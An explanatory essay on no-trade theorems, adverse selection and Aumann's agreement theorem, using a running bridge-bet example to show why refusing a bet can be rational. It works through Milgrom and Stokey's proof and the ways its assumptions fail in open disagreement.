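# No-trade theorems and adverse selection as reasons to refuse a bet

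## Why might an offer to bet change what you believe?

A no-trade theorem is a result in economics showing that rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot agree to bet merely because each has seen different evidence. Adverse selection is the tendency for the people willing to take the other side of a deal to be those who know it favours them. Economists use both ideas mainly to study markets, but they apply equally to a bet between two people. They are relevant to public arguments, including those about the future of artificial intelligence, where it is common for one person to make a forecast, another to offer a bet on it, and onlookers to treat a refusal as a sign that the forecaster did not mean it.

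### What a bet is worth

Suppose Ann thinks a new bridge will probably open by the end of June. Her credence, the probability she assigns to this claim, is 0.75. Ben offers to sell her a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the bridge opens by then and nothing if it does not. The price of the bet is the cost of the ticket per dollar of payout, here 0.60. Ann gains $40 if the bridge opens on time and loses $60 if it does not, so the expected value of the bet is 0.75 × $40 − 0.25 × $60 = $15. This is the average she would gain over many such bets if her credences were accurate. For a ticket that pays $1, with credence q and price p, the expected value is q − p. Betting for the event therefore pays on average when q is above p, and betting against it pays when q is below p.

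The same comparison works with odds ratios, where each probability is divided by its complement. Ann's 0.75 becomes 3 and the price of 0.60 becomes 1.5, so the ticket looks good to her because 3 is more than 1.5. Odds ratios are convenient because new evidence multiplies them. If Ann hears something that is twice as likely when the bridge is on schedule as when it is late, her ratio goes from 3 to 6, a credence of about 0.86.

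*Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris 1997) describes a bet at price p as a transfer between two people. The one betting against pays 1 − p if the event happens, and the one betting for pays p if it does not. When neither has private information, meaning evidence the other lacks, they will bet whenever one credence is above the price and the other is below it. If Ben's credence is 0.40, he expects to gain $20 from selling the ticket, while Ann expects to gain $15 from buying it. They cannot both be right, because a money bet is zero-sum, meaning that under any single probability for the bridge, Ann's expected gain is exactly Ben's expected loss. Someone may sell a house because they need to move, but Ben has no such motive for selling the ticket, so Ann has some reason to wonder why he wants to.

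Suppose Ben tosses a fair coin, looks at it and keeps it covered. Ann's credence in heads is reasonably 0.5, but if she offers to take either side of a bet at a price of 0.50, Ben can pick the winning side every time. Ann should therefore use in the formula the credence she would have after learning that Ben wants this bet, on this side, at this price. With the coin, that credence is 0 or 1, depending on which side Ben picks. With the bridge, it is below 0.75, and how far below depends on how likely Ann thinks it is that Ben knows something.

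### The inference from refusal

Ann says her credence in a claim is 0.75, but she refuses a bet on it priced at 0.60, which is worth $15 to her by her own estimate. The ordinary inference is that she does not really believe what she said, because someone who believes a claim should accept any bet on it that looks favourable by their stated credence. This inference ignores the possibility that the offer itself changed her credence.

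The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on the economics website Econlib in 2021 that refusing to bet at all shows that "deep down, you know that you don't know what you're ...". He argued more moderately that bets make people state their claims clearly and make errors more expensive, that a single bet proves little, and that a long record of wins is a strong sign of good judgment. Caplan was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who, by Caplan's account, gives bets no value as evidence and asks why anyone with such foresight does not run a successful hedge fund. Caplan replied that a person may be right about next year's unemployment rate and still be unable to profit on the stock market, because share prices may already reflect the same forecast. A direct bet on unemployment avoids that problem, because the bettor only has to be right about unemployment and find someone who disagrees.

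That is a good answer to Cowen, but it assumes that Caplan will profit, which he will if he is right, and the offer puts that in doubt. Ann needs to know whether she is still likely to be right, given that Ben is ready to bet on the opposite. One commenter on the Econlib post described learning this as a young teenager, after making three or four bets with a brother, feeling completely sure each time and losing them all. For under $10, the commenter learned that when the brother was willing to bet, he was probably right. After that, turning down the brother's bets would have been sensible, and would not have shown that the commenter's earlier confidence was a pretence.

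Another commenter pointed out that an offer to bet is strong evidence only when the person making it plausibly knows something they have not said. If two people without internet access disagree about the capital of Turkey and only one will bet, a listener can learn a good deal from the offer, because the willing one probably remembers something. In a public debate about the effects of a policy, where both sides have laid out their facts, willingness to bet may reflect appetite for risk more than hidden knowledge.

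Also, Caplan was criticizing people who refuse *every* bet. Ann's refusal of one ticket from Ben is much weaker evidence about her than a refusal to bet with anyone at any price would be.

### What the founders of subjective probability noticed

The inference from refusal is close to standard theory. In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, rational people act as if they assign a probability to every event and maximise expected utility, where utility measures how much they value each outcome. As Morris points out, the theory implies that a person should be willing to take either side of a bet on any event at odds that match the probability they assign to it. But the people who first proposed measuring belief by betting knew that offering a bet could change the belief.

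Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, wrote in the 1920s that the old method of measuring a person's belief, by proposing a bet and seeing the lowest odds the person will accept, was fundamentally sound. One of his reservations was that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion", though he did not specify a cause. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, was more specific. In his 1937 scheme, a person names a price for a bet on an event, an opponent chooses which side to take, and the price counts as the person's probability. In a footnote added in 1964, de Finetti conceded that those who take the bets may have better information than the person, or even know the outcome, and that this would lead into game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

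Even when neither bettor has private information about the event, someone facing an opponent can do better by naming a price that differs from her credence. Suppose Ann's credence is 0.75 and she knows that Ben's is 0.40. If she names 0.75, her expected gain is zero whichever side he takes. If she names 0.45, Ben will still prefer to bet against the bridge, and Ann pays 45 cents for a ticket she values at 75. Her best price is therefore better evidence of Ben's credence than of her own.

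According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti worried that either party to a bet might exploit a difference in information, competence or shrewdness, and he later came to prefer a scoring rule, which involves no opponent. Under such a rule, a person states a number d and incurs a penalty proportional to (1 − d)² if the event happens and d² if it does not. Someone whose credence is q minimizes the expected penalty by stating q, since any other answer adds an amount proportional to (d − q)². The rule therefore rewards honesty without anyone taking the other side, so there is no opponent whose eagerness to bet could be evidence about the event. Ann would have an incentive to state her true credence of 0.75 under this rule, and she could still sensibly turn down Ben's bet.

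Vicig and Seidenfeld report in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011) that de Finetti also accepted, in agreement with Savage in 1962, that nobody is actually willing to take all the bets the idealised theory demands. They were responding to the statistician Cedric Smith, who had proposed giving each person two prices. The person would bet for the event below the lower price and against it above the higher one, and could abstain in between. Economists call this refusal range a bid–ask spread.

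De Finetti and Savage thought that a refusal range wasted money. In their example, a seller offers 100 tickets on an event and 100 on its opposite, one at each whole price from 1 to 100 euros (the currency is a modern substitution), and each winning ticket pays 100. Whatever happens, a buyer with a single probability of 0.63 ends up 90 euros better off than a buyer who refuses all prices between 0.53 and 0.73. Vicig and Seidenfeld answer that a buyer with a refusal range need not judge each ticket in isolation, and that the seller is being foolish anyway, since buying the 50 cheapest tickets on each side brings a certain profit of 2,450 euros. The seller also offers tickets on both sides at every price instead of choosing favourable bets, so the buyer learns nothing about the event from the offers. The example therefore doesn't address de Finetti's own worry about better-informed opponents.

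The French mathematician Émile Borel described that worry in 1924, before either Ramsey or de Finetti, using poker as his example. Each player bets on their own hand against the others. A large bet tends to make the other players think that the bettor holds good cards, so the bet, in Borel's words, "modifies the judgement which the bet is about". Borel thought that studying such games might open a new chapter in the theory of probability, and Morris suggests reading this as a proposal to create game theory for exactly this problem.

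Morris also quotes an example from John Hartigan's 1983 textbook on Bayesian statistics. You are in a room full of knowledgeable meteorologists and declare that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95. "They all rush at you waving money." Hartigan asks whether you would then change your probability. At a price of 0.95, someone who bets against rain risks 5 cents to win 95, so a meteorologist who put the chance of rain at 0.90 would gladly take that bet. The rush means that a crowd of experts put the chance below 0.95, which is a reason to lower your own number before taking anyone's money. The meteorologists' private information includes skill as well as data. Morris adds that the rush should move you even if they had already shared all their data, because they are better than you at interpreting it.

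### Three reasons to turn Ben down

Adverse selection and the no-trade theorems concern what an offer to bet reveals. People also refuse bets for unrelated reasons: they dislike risk, the stakes are too small to be worth the trouble, or a public loss would hurt their reputation. Three other reasons do depend on what the offer reveals, and people often confuse them with one another.

Ben may know more than Ann, perhaps because he has read an engineer's report on the bridge. Ann does not need to be sure of this. Morris observes that anyone who does not know the true probability of an event lacks some information by definition, so they need only think that their opponent might have it. The economist Truman Bewley rejected this explanation of why people with different opinions bet so little. He argued that people usually seem very fond of their own decisions. That is a fair point about how people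 behave, but people can be too fond of their own decisions, and Ann would still be right to allow for the possibility that Ben has read such a report.

Ben may instead know nothing special about the bridge but have chosen the terms carefully. He picked the topic, the date, the price and his side of the bet. He may have noticed that his wording requires the bridge to be open to cars, when Ann was thinking of the footpath. Or he may have heard Ann make fifty forecasts that month and offered to bet only on the one that looked worst. Morris suggests that people have a rule of thumb that anyone who asks for odds at which they would bet either way is probably about to exploit them. Ann could address this problem by writing the terms herself or having a neutral third party write them, but that would not protect her against private information such as the engineer's report.

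The remaining reason applies even when Ann and Ben are equally well informed and a stranger has set the price. Suppose both start with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge will open on time, and each privately sees one clue. A clue is good with probability 2/3 if the bridge will open on time and with probability 1/3 if it will not. Ann's clue is good, which raises her credence to 2/3, so a ticket at 60 cents looks worth buying. But Ben will sell at that price only if his clue is bad, since a good one would raise his credence to 2/3 as well. If he agrees to sell, the two clues cancel out and the right credence is 0.5, so Ann has paid 60 cents for a ticket worth 50. At a price of 40 cents, Ben would be the loser by the same reasoning.

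A lower price does not automatically solve this. Morris notes that as the odds move in one person's favour, the other becomes more cautious and accepts only on stronger evidence. Their acceptance is then worse news for the buyer than before, and the buyer has to weigh that against the better price. In the example with one clue each, no price leaves both Ann and Ben expecting to gain once each has allowed for the other's willingness to bet. The no-trade theorems extend that result to any kind of private evidence, provided the two start from the same probabilities.

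## What do the no-trade theorems prove?

In the example with two clues, Ann and Ben could not agree on a price because each could work out what the other's acceptance meant. Milgrom and Stokey proved a much more general version of this result in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), and most later work on the subject starts from their theorem. The theorem depends on a precise account of what each person knows, including what each knows about the other's knowledge.

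### What each side knows

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate their theorem with a small example involving two traders, and Ann and Ben can play the parts. The question is again whether the bridge will open on time. An inspector has given the site a code from 1 to 5. The code is not a grade, so a higher number is neither better nor worse. Ann and Ben both know the probabilities in the table, which apply before anyone has seen the code, but each of them can read the code only in part. (The bridge and the inspector are additions. The numbers, and what each trader can tell, are Milgrom and Stokey's.)

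| Code | Probability of this code and bridge on time | Probability of this code and bridge late | Ann can tell that the code is | Ben can tell that the code is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

A *state* is a full description of everything relevant, which here means one code and one outcome for the bridge. A person's *information partition* divides the states into groups called cells. The person can always tell which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. Ann's partition of the codes is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, and Ben's is {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}. A person knows a claim if it is true in every state in their cell. If the code is 3, for example, Ann knows that it is above 2 but not that it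 is odd.

The cells of a partition never overlap, which is a stricter requirement than it looks. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos (2021) imagines that a decaying ozone layer would give off gamma rays. Scientists who detected the rays would investigate and find the decay. If there were no rays, they might never think to look for them, and would still not know whether the ozone was decaying. They would then consider decay possible with or without rays, so their information would not form a partition. A fully rational scientist would draw a conclusion from the absence of rays, as Sherlock Holmes did from the dog that did not bark. Ann must likewise be able to learn from things that do not happen, such as Ben not accepting a bet.

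The theorem also needs the concept of common knowledge. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) defines an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. This is much stronger than both of them knowing it. Suppose the code is 3. Ann and Ben both know that it is not 5. But Ann thinks it might be 4, and if it were 4, Ben would think it might be 5. Ann therefore does not know that Ben knows that the code is not 5, so it is not common knowledge that the code is not 5.

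Aumann also found a way to check for common knowledge without going through an infinite list of statements. The method starts with the true state and adds every state that either person considers possible there. It then does the same for each added state until there is nothing left to add. An event is common knowledge if it is true in every state in the resulting set. When the code is 3, the first step adds 2 and 4, and the next adds 1 and 5, so the only facts about the code that are common knowledge are those that hold for all five. The set always consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, and also of whole cells of Ben's, because the method never stops partway through a cell. The proof of the theorem uses this property.

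### Three ways of thinking about the same bet

Suppose the code is 3 and someone proposes a bet in which Ben pays Ann $1 if the bridge opens on time and Ann pays Ben $1 if it is late. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Milgrom and Stokey consider three ways Ann and Ben might decide whether to accept.

If they are naive, each looks only at their own information. Ann knows that the code is 3 or 4. In the table, those codes have a total probability of 0.20 with the bridge on time and 0.10 with it late, so her credence that it will be on time is 2/3. Ben knows that the code is 2 or 3, and by the same calculation his credence that it will be late is 2/3. Each expects to gain 33 cents, so both accept.

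Ann might instead ask what she could learn from Ben's acceptance. If the code is 3, Ben has a credence of 2/3 in his own side and will accept. If it is 4, he knows only that it is 4 or 5, so his credence that the bridge will be late is 0.25/0.45, or 5/9. That is still more than half, so he will accept too. Ann concludes that his acceptance is no evidence about the code, keeps her credence of 2/3 and takes the bet. Ben reasons in the same way about codes 2 and 3 and also takes it. Milgrom and Stokey call this first-order sophistication. Ann's mistake is to assume that Ben is naive and does not ask what he could learn from her acceptance.

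To correct this, it is easiest to begin with the extreme codes:

1. If the code is 1, Ben knows it. His credence that the bridge will be late is only 0.05/0.25, or 1/5, so he refuses.
2. If Ann knows that the code is 1 or 2, she can therefore infer from Ben's acceptance that it is 2. The bridge then has only a 1/4 chance of being on time, and she would lose 50 cents on average. She refuses whenever she sees "1 or 2".
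3. The same argument works from the other end. Ann refuses if the code is 5, so Ben refuses whenever he sees "4 or 5".
4. If Ann knows that the code is 3 or 4, she now knows that Ben would refuse at 4. If he accepts, the code is 3, and at 3 the bridge is equally likely to be on time or late. Ben, who sees "2 or 3", reaches the same conclusion from Ann's acceptance.

So the bet can take place only when the code is 3. Neither expects to gain from it then, so both refuse if they dislike risk even slightly.

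Ann could therefore sincerely report a credence of 2/3, based on her own information, and still be right to refuse the bet.

Ann and Ben have both ruled out codes 1 and 5, but the argument starts from these codes because neither can be sure that the other has ruled them out. Under naive reasoning, Ann knows that Ben will accept and Ben knows that Ann will. But Ann does not know that Ben knows this about her, because at code 4 he would have to allow for code 5, where she refuses. The naive bet is possible because they both know that they are both willing to bet, but this is not common knowledge. Morris (2009) points out in *Trade and Information* that trade remains possible with any finite number of levels of "I know that you know".

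### What Milgrom and Stokey assumed

Ann and Ben started from the same table. This is the common prior assumption, under which everyone assigns the same probability to every state before seeing any evidence. Any later difference between their credences must then come from a difference in evidence. Milgrom and Stokey assumed only a weaker condition, concordant beliefs, which means that people agree about how likely each piece of evidence would be given each outcome, even if they disagree about how likely the outcomes are. If θ is the outcome and x is the evidence, a common prior means that p(θ, x) is the same for everyone, while concordance requires only that p(x | θ) is the same.

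For example, suppose Ann and Ben start with their earlier credences of 0.75 and 0.40, but both think a certain good clue is twice as likely if the bridge is on schedule as if it isn't. The clue then doubles each person's odds that the bridge is on schedule. They agree on how strong the clue is as evidence, even though they disagree about how likely the bridge is to be on schedule.

Two people with such different starting points do have a reason to bet, which is consistent with the theorem. Milgrom and Stokey assume that they have already made all the bets they want to make because of that disagreement. Economists call this starting position Pareto-optimal, meaning that no further trade could make one person better off by their own estimate without making another worse off.

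For example, suppose Ann and Ben have $100 each and are both just risk-averse enough that halving their money would be as bad as doubling it would be good. They can trade tickets that pay $1 if the bridge is on time. At 57.5 cents, Ann wants to buy as many tickets as Ben wants to sell, so she buys about 72 from him. Ann will then have about $130 if the bridge is on time and $59 if it is late, while Ben will have about $70 or $141. They still disagree about the odds, but they have already bet so much that Ann does not want to buy another ticket at that price and Ben does not want to sell one. Now suppose they both see the good clue. Ann's credence rises to 0.86 and Ben's to 0.57. Given the bets they already hold, each now values one more ticket at 73 cents, so the price rises to 73 cents and nobody trades.

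In that example, both of them saw the clue. The theorem covers evidence that only one person sees, for any number of traders and any kind of goods. There are finitely many states, and every trader gives each of them a probability above zero. The remaining assumptions are:

- Every trader is at least weakly risk-averse, so nobody prefers a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain.
- The starting position is Pareto-optimal with respect to trades whose terms depend only on the outcome, such as whether the bridge is on time.
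- The traders' prior beliefs are concordant.
- Each trader observes their own private information, along with anything they can infer from prices and from other people's behaviour.
- When the trade takes place, it is common knowledge that its terms depend only on the outcome, that it is feasible, and that every trader likes it at least as much as not trading. A trade is feasible if it does not hand out more than there is and leaves nobody with less than nothing.

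Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between making the trade and not trading. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, no actual trade meets the conditions.

An ordinary bet easily meets this assumption. If Ann and Ben share a prior and have no other stake in the bridge, their position is Pareto-optimal before they bet, because a money bet between them is zero-sum. The assumption fails if Ann owns a ferry that will lose its passengers when the bridge opens. She may want to bet that the bridge will be on time as insurance, and Ben may be happy to sell her the tickets at a suitable price. The theorem applies to her only after she has insured herself.

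### The proof

Milgrom and Stokey argue by contradiction. Suppose that, after Ann and Ben have seen their private evidence, it is common knowledge that both like some trade at least as much as not trading. Suppose also that Ann strictly prefers the trade. Let R be the set of states produced by Aumann's procedure, starting from the true one. Since their willingness to trade is common knowledge, they are both willing at every state in R. In each of her cells within R, Ann therefore expects to do at least as well with the trade as without it, and so does Ben in each of his.

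Before either of them had seen any evidence, Ann and Ben could have considered an agreement to make the trade if the true state turns out to be in R and to do nothing otherwise. R consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, so the agreement's value to her is the probability-weighted average of its values in those cells. None of these values is negative and at least one is positive, so Ann would have wanted the agreement. R also consists of whole cells of Ben's partition, so he would have been willing to sign it.

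This nearly contradicts the assumption that there were no gains left at the start, but that assumption only covers trades that depend on the outcome, and this agreement also depends on the evidence, through R. Milgrom and Stokey remove the dependence on evidence by averaging. Suppose that when the bridge is on time, there is a 60% chance that the state is in R, and that the trade pays Ann $10 if it is and nothing otherwise. They replace this with a certain payment of $6 whenever the bridge is on time, and do the same for every other outcome and trader. Because beliefs are concordant, Ann and Ben agree on the 60%, so what one expects to receive still matches what the other expects to pay. Because they are risk-averse, they like the certain payment at least as much as the gamble. Before any evidence arrived, Ben would therefore have accepted the new trade and Ann would have strictly preferred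 it to not trading, which contradicts the assumption because the new trade depends only on the outcome.

That leaves trades that everyone is willing to make but nobody expects to gain from. Strict risk aversion also rules these out. Someone who is strictly risk-averse and indifferent between a risky trade and nothing would prefer to make half the trade. If everyone felt this way, half the averaged trade would have been an improvement for all of them at the start, which is again impossible.

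For a money bet between two people with a common prior, the argument is much shorter. If Ann expects to gain in every one of her cells within R, she expects to gain on average over R, and the same holds for Ben. But both averages use the same probabilities over the same set, and whatever one gains the other loses, so the averages add up to zero and cannot both be positive. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, state that two risk-neutral people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet.

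This also explains what goes wrong for the naive bettors in the five-code example. Naive Ann accepts at codes 1 to 4 and naive Ben at codes 2 to 5, so the bet takes place at 2, 3 and 4. Those codes have a total probability of 0.25 with the bridge on time and 0.25 with it late, so neither side gains on average. Yet Ann expects to gain in every cell in which she accepts. When she sees "1 or 2", for instance, she expects to gain 11 cents. Her calculation includes code 1, at which she would win four times out of five, but Ben always refuses at code 1. The averaging step of the proof does not apply to the set {2, 3, 4} because it contains only part of Ann's cell {1, 2} and only part of Ben's cell {4, 5}.

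### Speculation and the Groucho Marx theorem

Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, built on a 1977 result by David Kreps and applied the shorter argument to markets. Tirole considered a purely speculative market, in which the traders' gains and losses add up to zero and nobody trades for insurance. The traders share a prior and know how the price depends on everyone's private information. Each trader must expect at least to break even, given the price and their own information, or they would stay out. This remains true on average over their private information, so each must also expect at least to break even given the price alone. Since the gains add up to zero, each of these expected gains must be zero. Risk-averse traders therefore do not trade, and risk-neutral traders may trade but do not expect to profit.

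Tirole illustrates this with a seminar. The speaker announces a proposition, and each person in the audience either knows nothing about it or has a counterexample. Those who know nothing will not bet against someone who has worked on the topic, so the speaker can infer that anyone who accepts a bet has a counterexample. The speaker therefore will not offer a bet, despite knowing more about the subject overall than anyone else in the room.

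Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that "I'd never join any club that would have me for a member." The joke captures the reasoning well, although in the theorem each side should be equally suspicious of the other's willingness to trade.

Milgrom and Stokey begin their paper with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Earlier economists had argued that such a trader could profit if he was too small to affect the price, but under the theorem's assumptions he cannot, because any attempt to trade on the report reveals its contents. This makes it hard to explain why anyone in a financial market would pay for such information, or how it reaches the price. Milgrom and Stokey acknowledged these questions and thought that only a detailed model of how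 prices form could answer them.

### What happens when people discuss a bet

In the full version of the five-code example, Ann and Ben reason silently. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius 1982) studies what happens when two people discuss a possible bet. It assumes that they share a prior and that their partitions are common knowledge, so each knows what kind of evidence the other could have, but not what the other has seen. It shows that just discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough private information to make it unacceptable.

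The five-code example shows how this can happen, provided that both speak truthfully. Suppose the code is 3 and neither Ann nor Ben has thought beyond their own information. Ann says that she would take the bet. She would have refused at code 5, so it is now common knowledge that the code is not 5. Ben says that he would take it too. He would have refused at code 1, and also at code 4, because with 5 excluded he would have known that the code was 4 and that the bridge had only a 1/4 chance of being late. His answer therefore leaves only 2 and 3. Ann already knew that the code was 3 or 4, so she now knows that it is 3, although neither of them has mentioned the code. Her credence falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the bet loses its appeal.

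Ann was sincere at each step and changed her mind for a good reason, even though backing out after finding someone to take her bet would look bad to an onlooker. Real arguments are likely to be much less tidy, because Ann would seldom know exactly what evidence Ben might have. If she did not know that he could tell code 1 from code 2, she could not draw such precise conclusions from his answer.

### What does not follow

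The theorem rules out a situation in which it is common knowledge that both sides want a bet and expect to gain from it. It does not show that a particular offer is bad. Suppose Ann reasons carefully and knows that Ben is naive. If she sees "3 or 4", Ben will accept at either code, so his acceptance gives her no information and the bet is still worth 33 cents to her. She should take it. If she sees "1 or 2", he will accept only at code 2, and she would lose 50 cents on average, so she should refuse. She faces the same opponent and price in both cases, and would accept both times if she considered only her own information. Her choices should differ because Ben's acceptance helps her infer the code only in the second case.

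Nor does the theorem imply that rational people never bet on their private evidence. *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* (Neeman 1996) showed that the no-trade result fails when rationality is not common knowledge. Even without that common knowledge, experience may stop some of this trade. In *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, Fudenberg and Levine (2005) studied risk-averse traders who meet repeatedly and learn from their results. These traders need not share a prior or know anything about one another's reasoning, but each must be able to tell how well they would have done by not trading. If differences in information are the only reason to trade, somebody must be losing, and that person will eventually notice and stop. The Econlib commenter who gave up betting against a brother after three or four losses seems to have learned in this way. Fudenberg and Levine do not claim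 that such trade never happens in practice, only that it needs some other motive, such as enjoyment of betting on horses.

Sometimes the less informed person should refuse a bet that the better informed person should be eager to make. In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) considers the case in which it is common knowledge that one party always knows the outcome. Nobody else should then accept a bet with that party, even if they all started from different priors. Ben's covered coin is an example, since he will only bet on the side he has seen.

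In most cases, though, neither person knows the outcome, and being better informed overall is not enough to make a bet safe. Tirole's speaker knows more than the audience and still has to refuse. In the five-code example, when the code is 1, Ben knows it and Ann knows only that it is 1 or 2, yet both refuse the bet. Ben refuses because he knows the bridge will probably be on time. He would gladly take the other side at even money, but if Ann could see that he wanted to, she would have a reason to refuse that bet too.

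## Which assumptions fail when people openly disagree?

Ann could cite the no-trade theorem as her reason for refusing Ben's bet. The main objection is that the theorem's assumptions also rule out the disagreement that led to the offer. If Ann and Ben are rational and started from the same probabilities, it cannot be common knowledge that her credence is 0.75 and his is 0.40. If they still disagree openly after a long discussion, at least one assumption must be false, and a bet may be possible for the same reason.

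### Aumann's agreement theorem

The objection rests on a theorem in Aumann's 1976 paper defining common knowledge. If two people have the same prior and their credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences are equal. The proof uses the set R from the previous section, which consists of whole cells of each person's partition. If Ann's credence is 0.75 in each of her cells within R, the probability of the event given R is 0.75. If Ben's credence is 0.40 in each of his cells within R, the same reasoning gives 0.40. A single prior cannot give the event two different probabilities given R, so the credences cannot differ.

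In Aumann's example, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. If Ann privately tosses one head and Ben one tail, their credences in heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Exchanging these numbers brings both to 1/2. Agreement can take longer if neither knows how many tosses the other made. Suppose Ann gets three heads in four tosses and Ben gets one in four. Their credences are again 2/3 and 1/3, but each may give more weight to their own tosses, since the other's number could come from a single toss. Aumann concluded that they would keep exchanging and revising their numbers until they agreed.

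Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree if those credences are not common knowledge. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the event happens in a and d. Ann can tell only whether the state is one of a and b or one of c and d. Ben can tell only whether it is d. If the state is a, Ann's credence is 1/2, Ben's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Ben's credence is not common knowledge, because he thinks the state might be c, and at c Ann would think it might be d, where Ben would be certain of the event.

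As in the five-code example, talking removes the disagreement. When Ben says "1/3", both can rule out d. Ann then repeats "1/2", which rules out c, because at c she would now know that the event had not happened. That leaves Ben with a and b, so he moves to 1/2. A public argument is much more like this conversation than like two people silently knowing each other's views.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe a simple sign that the theorem's assumptions have failed. If Ann and Ben are rational and share a prior, Ann should be unable to predict whether Ben's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. In most long-running arguments, both sides could easily make that prediction.

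### Different starting points

Suppose Ann and Ben have read the same two records, which show that a contractor finished six of its eight bridges on time and that twenty of the fifty bridges in the region were on time. Ann relies on the contractor's record and puts the probability that its next bridge will be on time at 0.75, while Ben relies on the region's record and puts it at 0.40. Neither has private information. They weigh the shared evidence differently, which in the theory counts as a difference in priors.

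Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers such differences only once people have finished betting on them. Ann and Ben have not started, so both still want to trade the ticket at 60 cents. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) identifies which beliefs rule out trade in different trading environments when priors differ. *Preferences, Common Knowledge and Speculative Trade* (Dow, Madrigal and Werlang, 1990) shows that new information leads to no further trade, even among people who disagree about what it means, if they could already trade on every contingency. Traders in a large financial market may roughly meet that condition, but two people who have just begun to argue about a bridge have not had the chance to make those trades.

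People can also disagree about how good one person's information is, as in this example from Morris's 2009 lecture slides on *Trade and Information*, with Ann and Ben as the bettors. An event has a 50% chance, and only Ann sees a clue about it. She thinks the clue is right 3/4 of the time, and Ben thinks it is right 2/3 of the time. Ann makes a prediction. Ben pays her $24 if it is correct, and she pays him $60 if it is wrong. Ann expects to gain $3 and Ben expects to gain $4. Ben knows that Ann has information he lacks, but he still wants the bet because the terms already allow for her advantage. In effect, they are betting on whether the clue is right more than 5/7 of the time, the accuracy at which both would break even.

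Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that such bets are still unsatisfactory in some way. In their example, one person puts the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year at 2/3, and another puts it at 1/3, so both are glad to stake a dollar against the other's. As with any money bet, no single probability would make the bet attractive to both, so at least one of them is wrong. This gives an outsider a good reason to doubt that the bet makes both people better off. It gives neither bettor a reason to refuse unless they think they are the one who is wrong, in which case they should also change their credence.

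### Nearly common knowledge

Ann might reply that nothing is ever quite common knowledge, since she may have misheard Ben or he may have been exaggerating. In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet addressed this possibility by replacing knowledge with confidence. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing that, and so on. They showed that if two people share a prior and their credences are common p-belief, those credences differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, reduced the limit to 1 − p and showed that it cannot go lower.

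In Neeman's example, a bag holds one ball numbered 1, nine numbered 2 and one numbered 3. Someone draws a ball, and Ann and Ben each have a credence in the event that its number is 1 or 2. Ann can tell only whether the ball is a 3, and Ben can tell only whether it is a 1. If it is a 2, Ann is certain of the event and Ben's credence is 0.9. Each is also 90% confident that the ball is a 2, and therefore that both of them have these credences. The credences are then common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1, the most that common 0.9-belief allows.

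Ann and Ben differ by 0.35 about the bridge, so their credences cannot be common p-belief for any p above 0.65. For a gap in common knowledge to explain their disagreement, at least one of them would need a doubt of 35% or more about what the other believes, or about what the other thinks they believe, and so on. That is a lot of doubt for two people who have repeatedly told each other their numbers. In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) similarly find that small gaps in common knowledge can explain only small disagreements. They use a different definition of near-common knowledge, which also covers conversations over a noisy channel.

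A small disagreement could still support a large bet, since people can raise the stakes, but disagreement alone is not enough to justify betting. In the example with the balls, Ann would pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and Ben values that ticket at 90 cents. He should still refuse to sell, because Ann will buy only if the ball is not a 3, when she is sure to win. Neeman showed more generally, in the other 1996 paper, on speculative trade, that if two people share a prior and are certain to act rationally, neither can strictly prefer a bet that has any chance of going ahead.

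Slight doubts about the other person's rationality can change this. Suppose Ben thinks that if the ball were a 3, there would be a 2% chance that Ann would buy a ticket by mistake. He offers her a ticket for $999 that pays $1,000 if the ball is a 2. Nine times out of ten the ball is a 2 and he loses $1. One time in ten it is a 3, and 2% of the time he gains $999. On average he expects to gain about $1.10, while Ann gains $1 for certain if the ball is a 2. They can multiply the stakes as far as their tolerance for risk allows. Ben only has to suspect that Ann might make the mistake, even if she never does. Neeman compares this to a trader who is always at work by nine, but whose colleagues suspect that others may suspect the trader is late.

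Sonsino (1995), in *"Impossibility of Speculation" Theorems with Noisy Information*, found that the no-trade result holds in the limit as noise in people's information shrinks to zero, but can fail at some positive amounts of noise. How much this matters depends on how people make the bet. Neeman notes that a handshake instantly makes a trade common knowledge, whereas traders who send orders to a market maker do not know whether anyone will match them. A public bet between two named people is much more like a handshake.

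### Something else to gain

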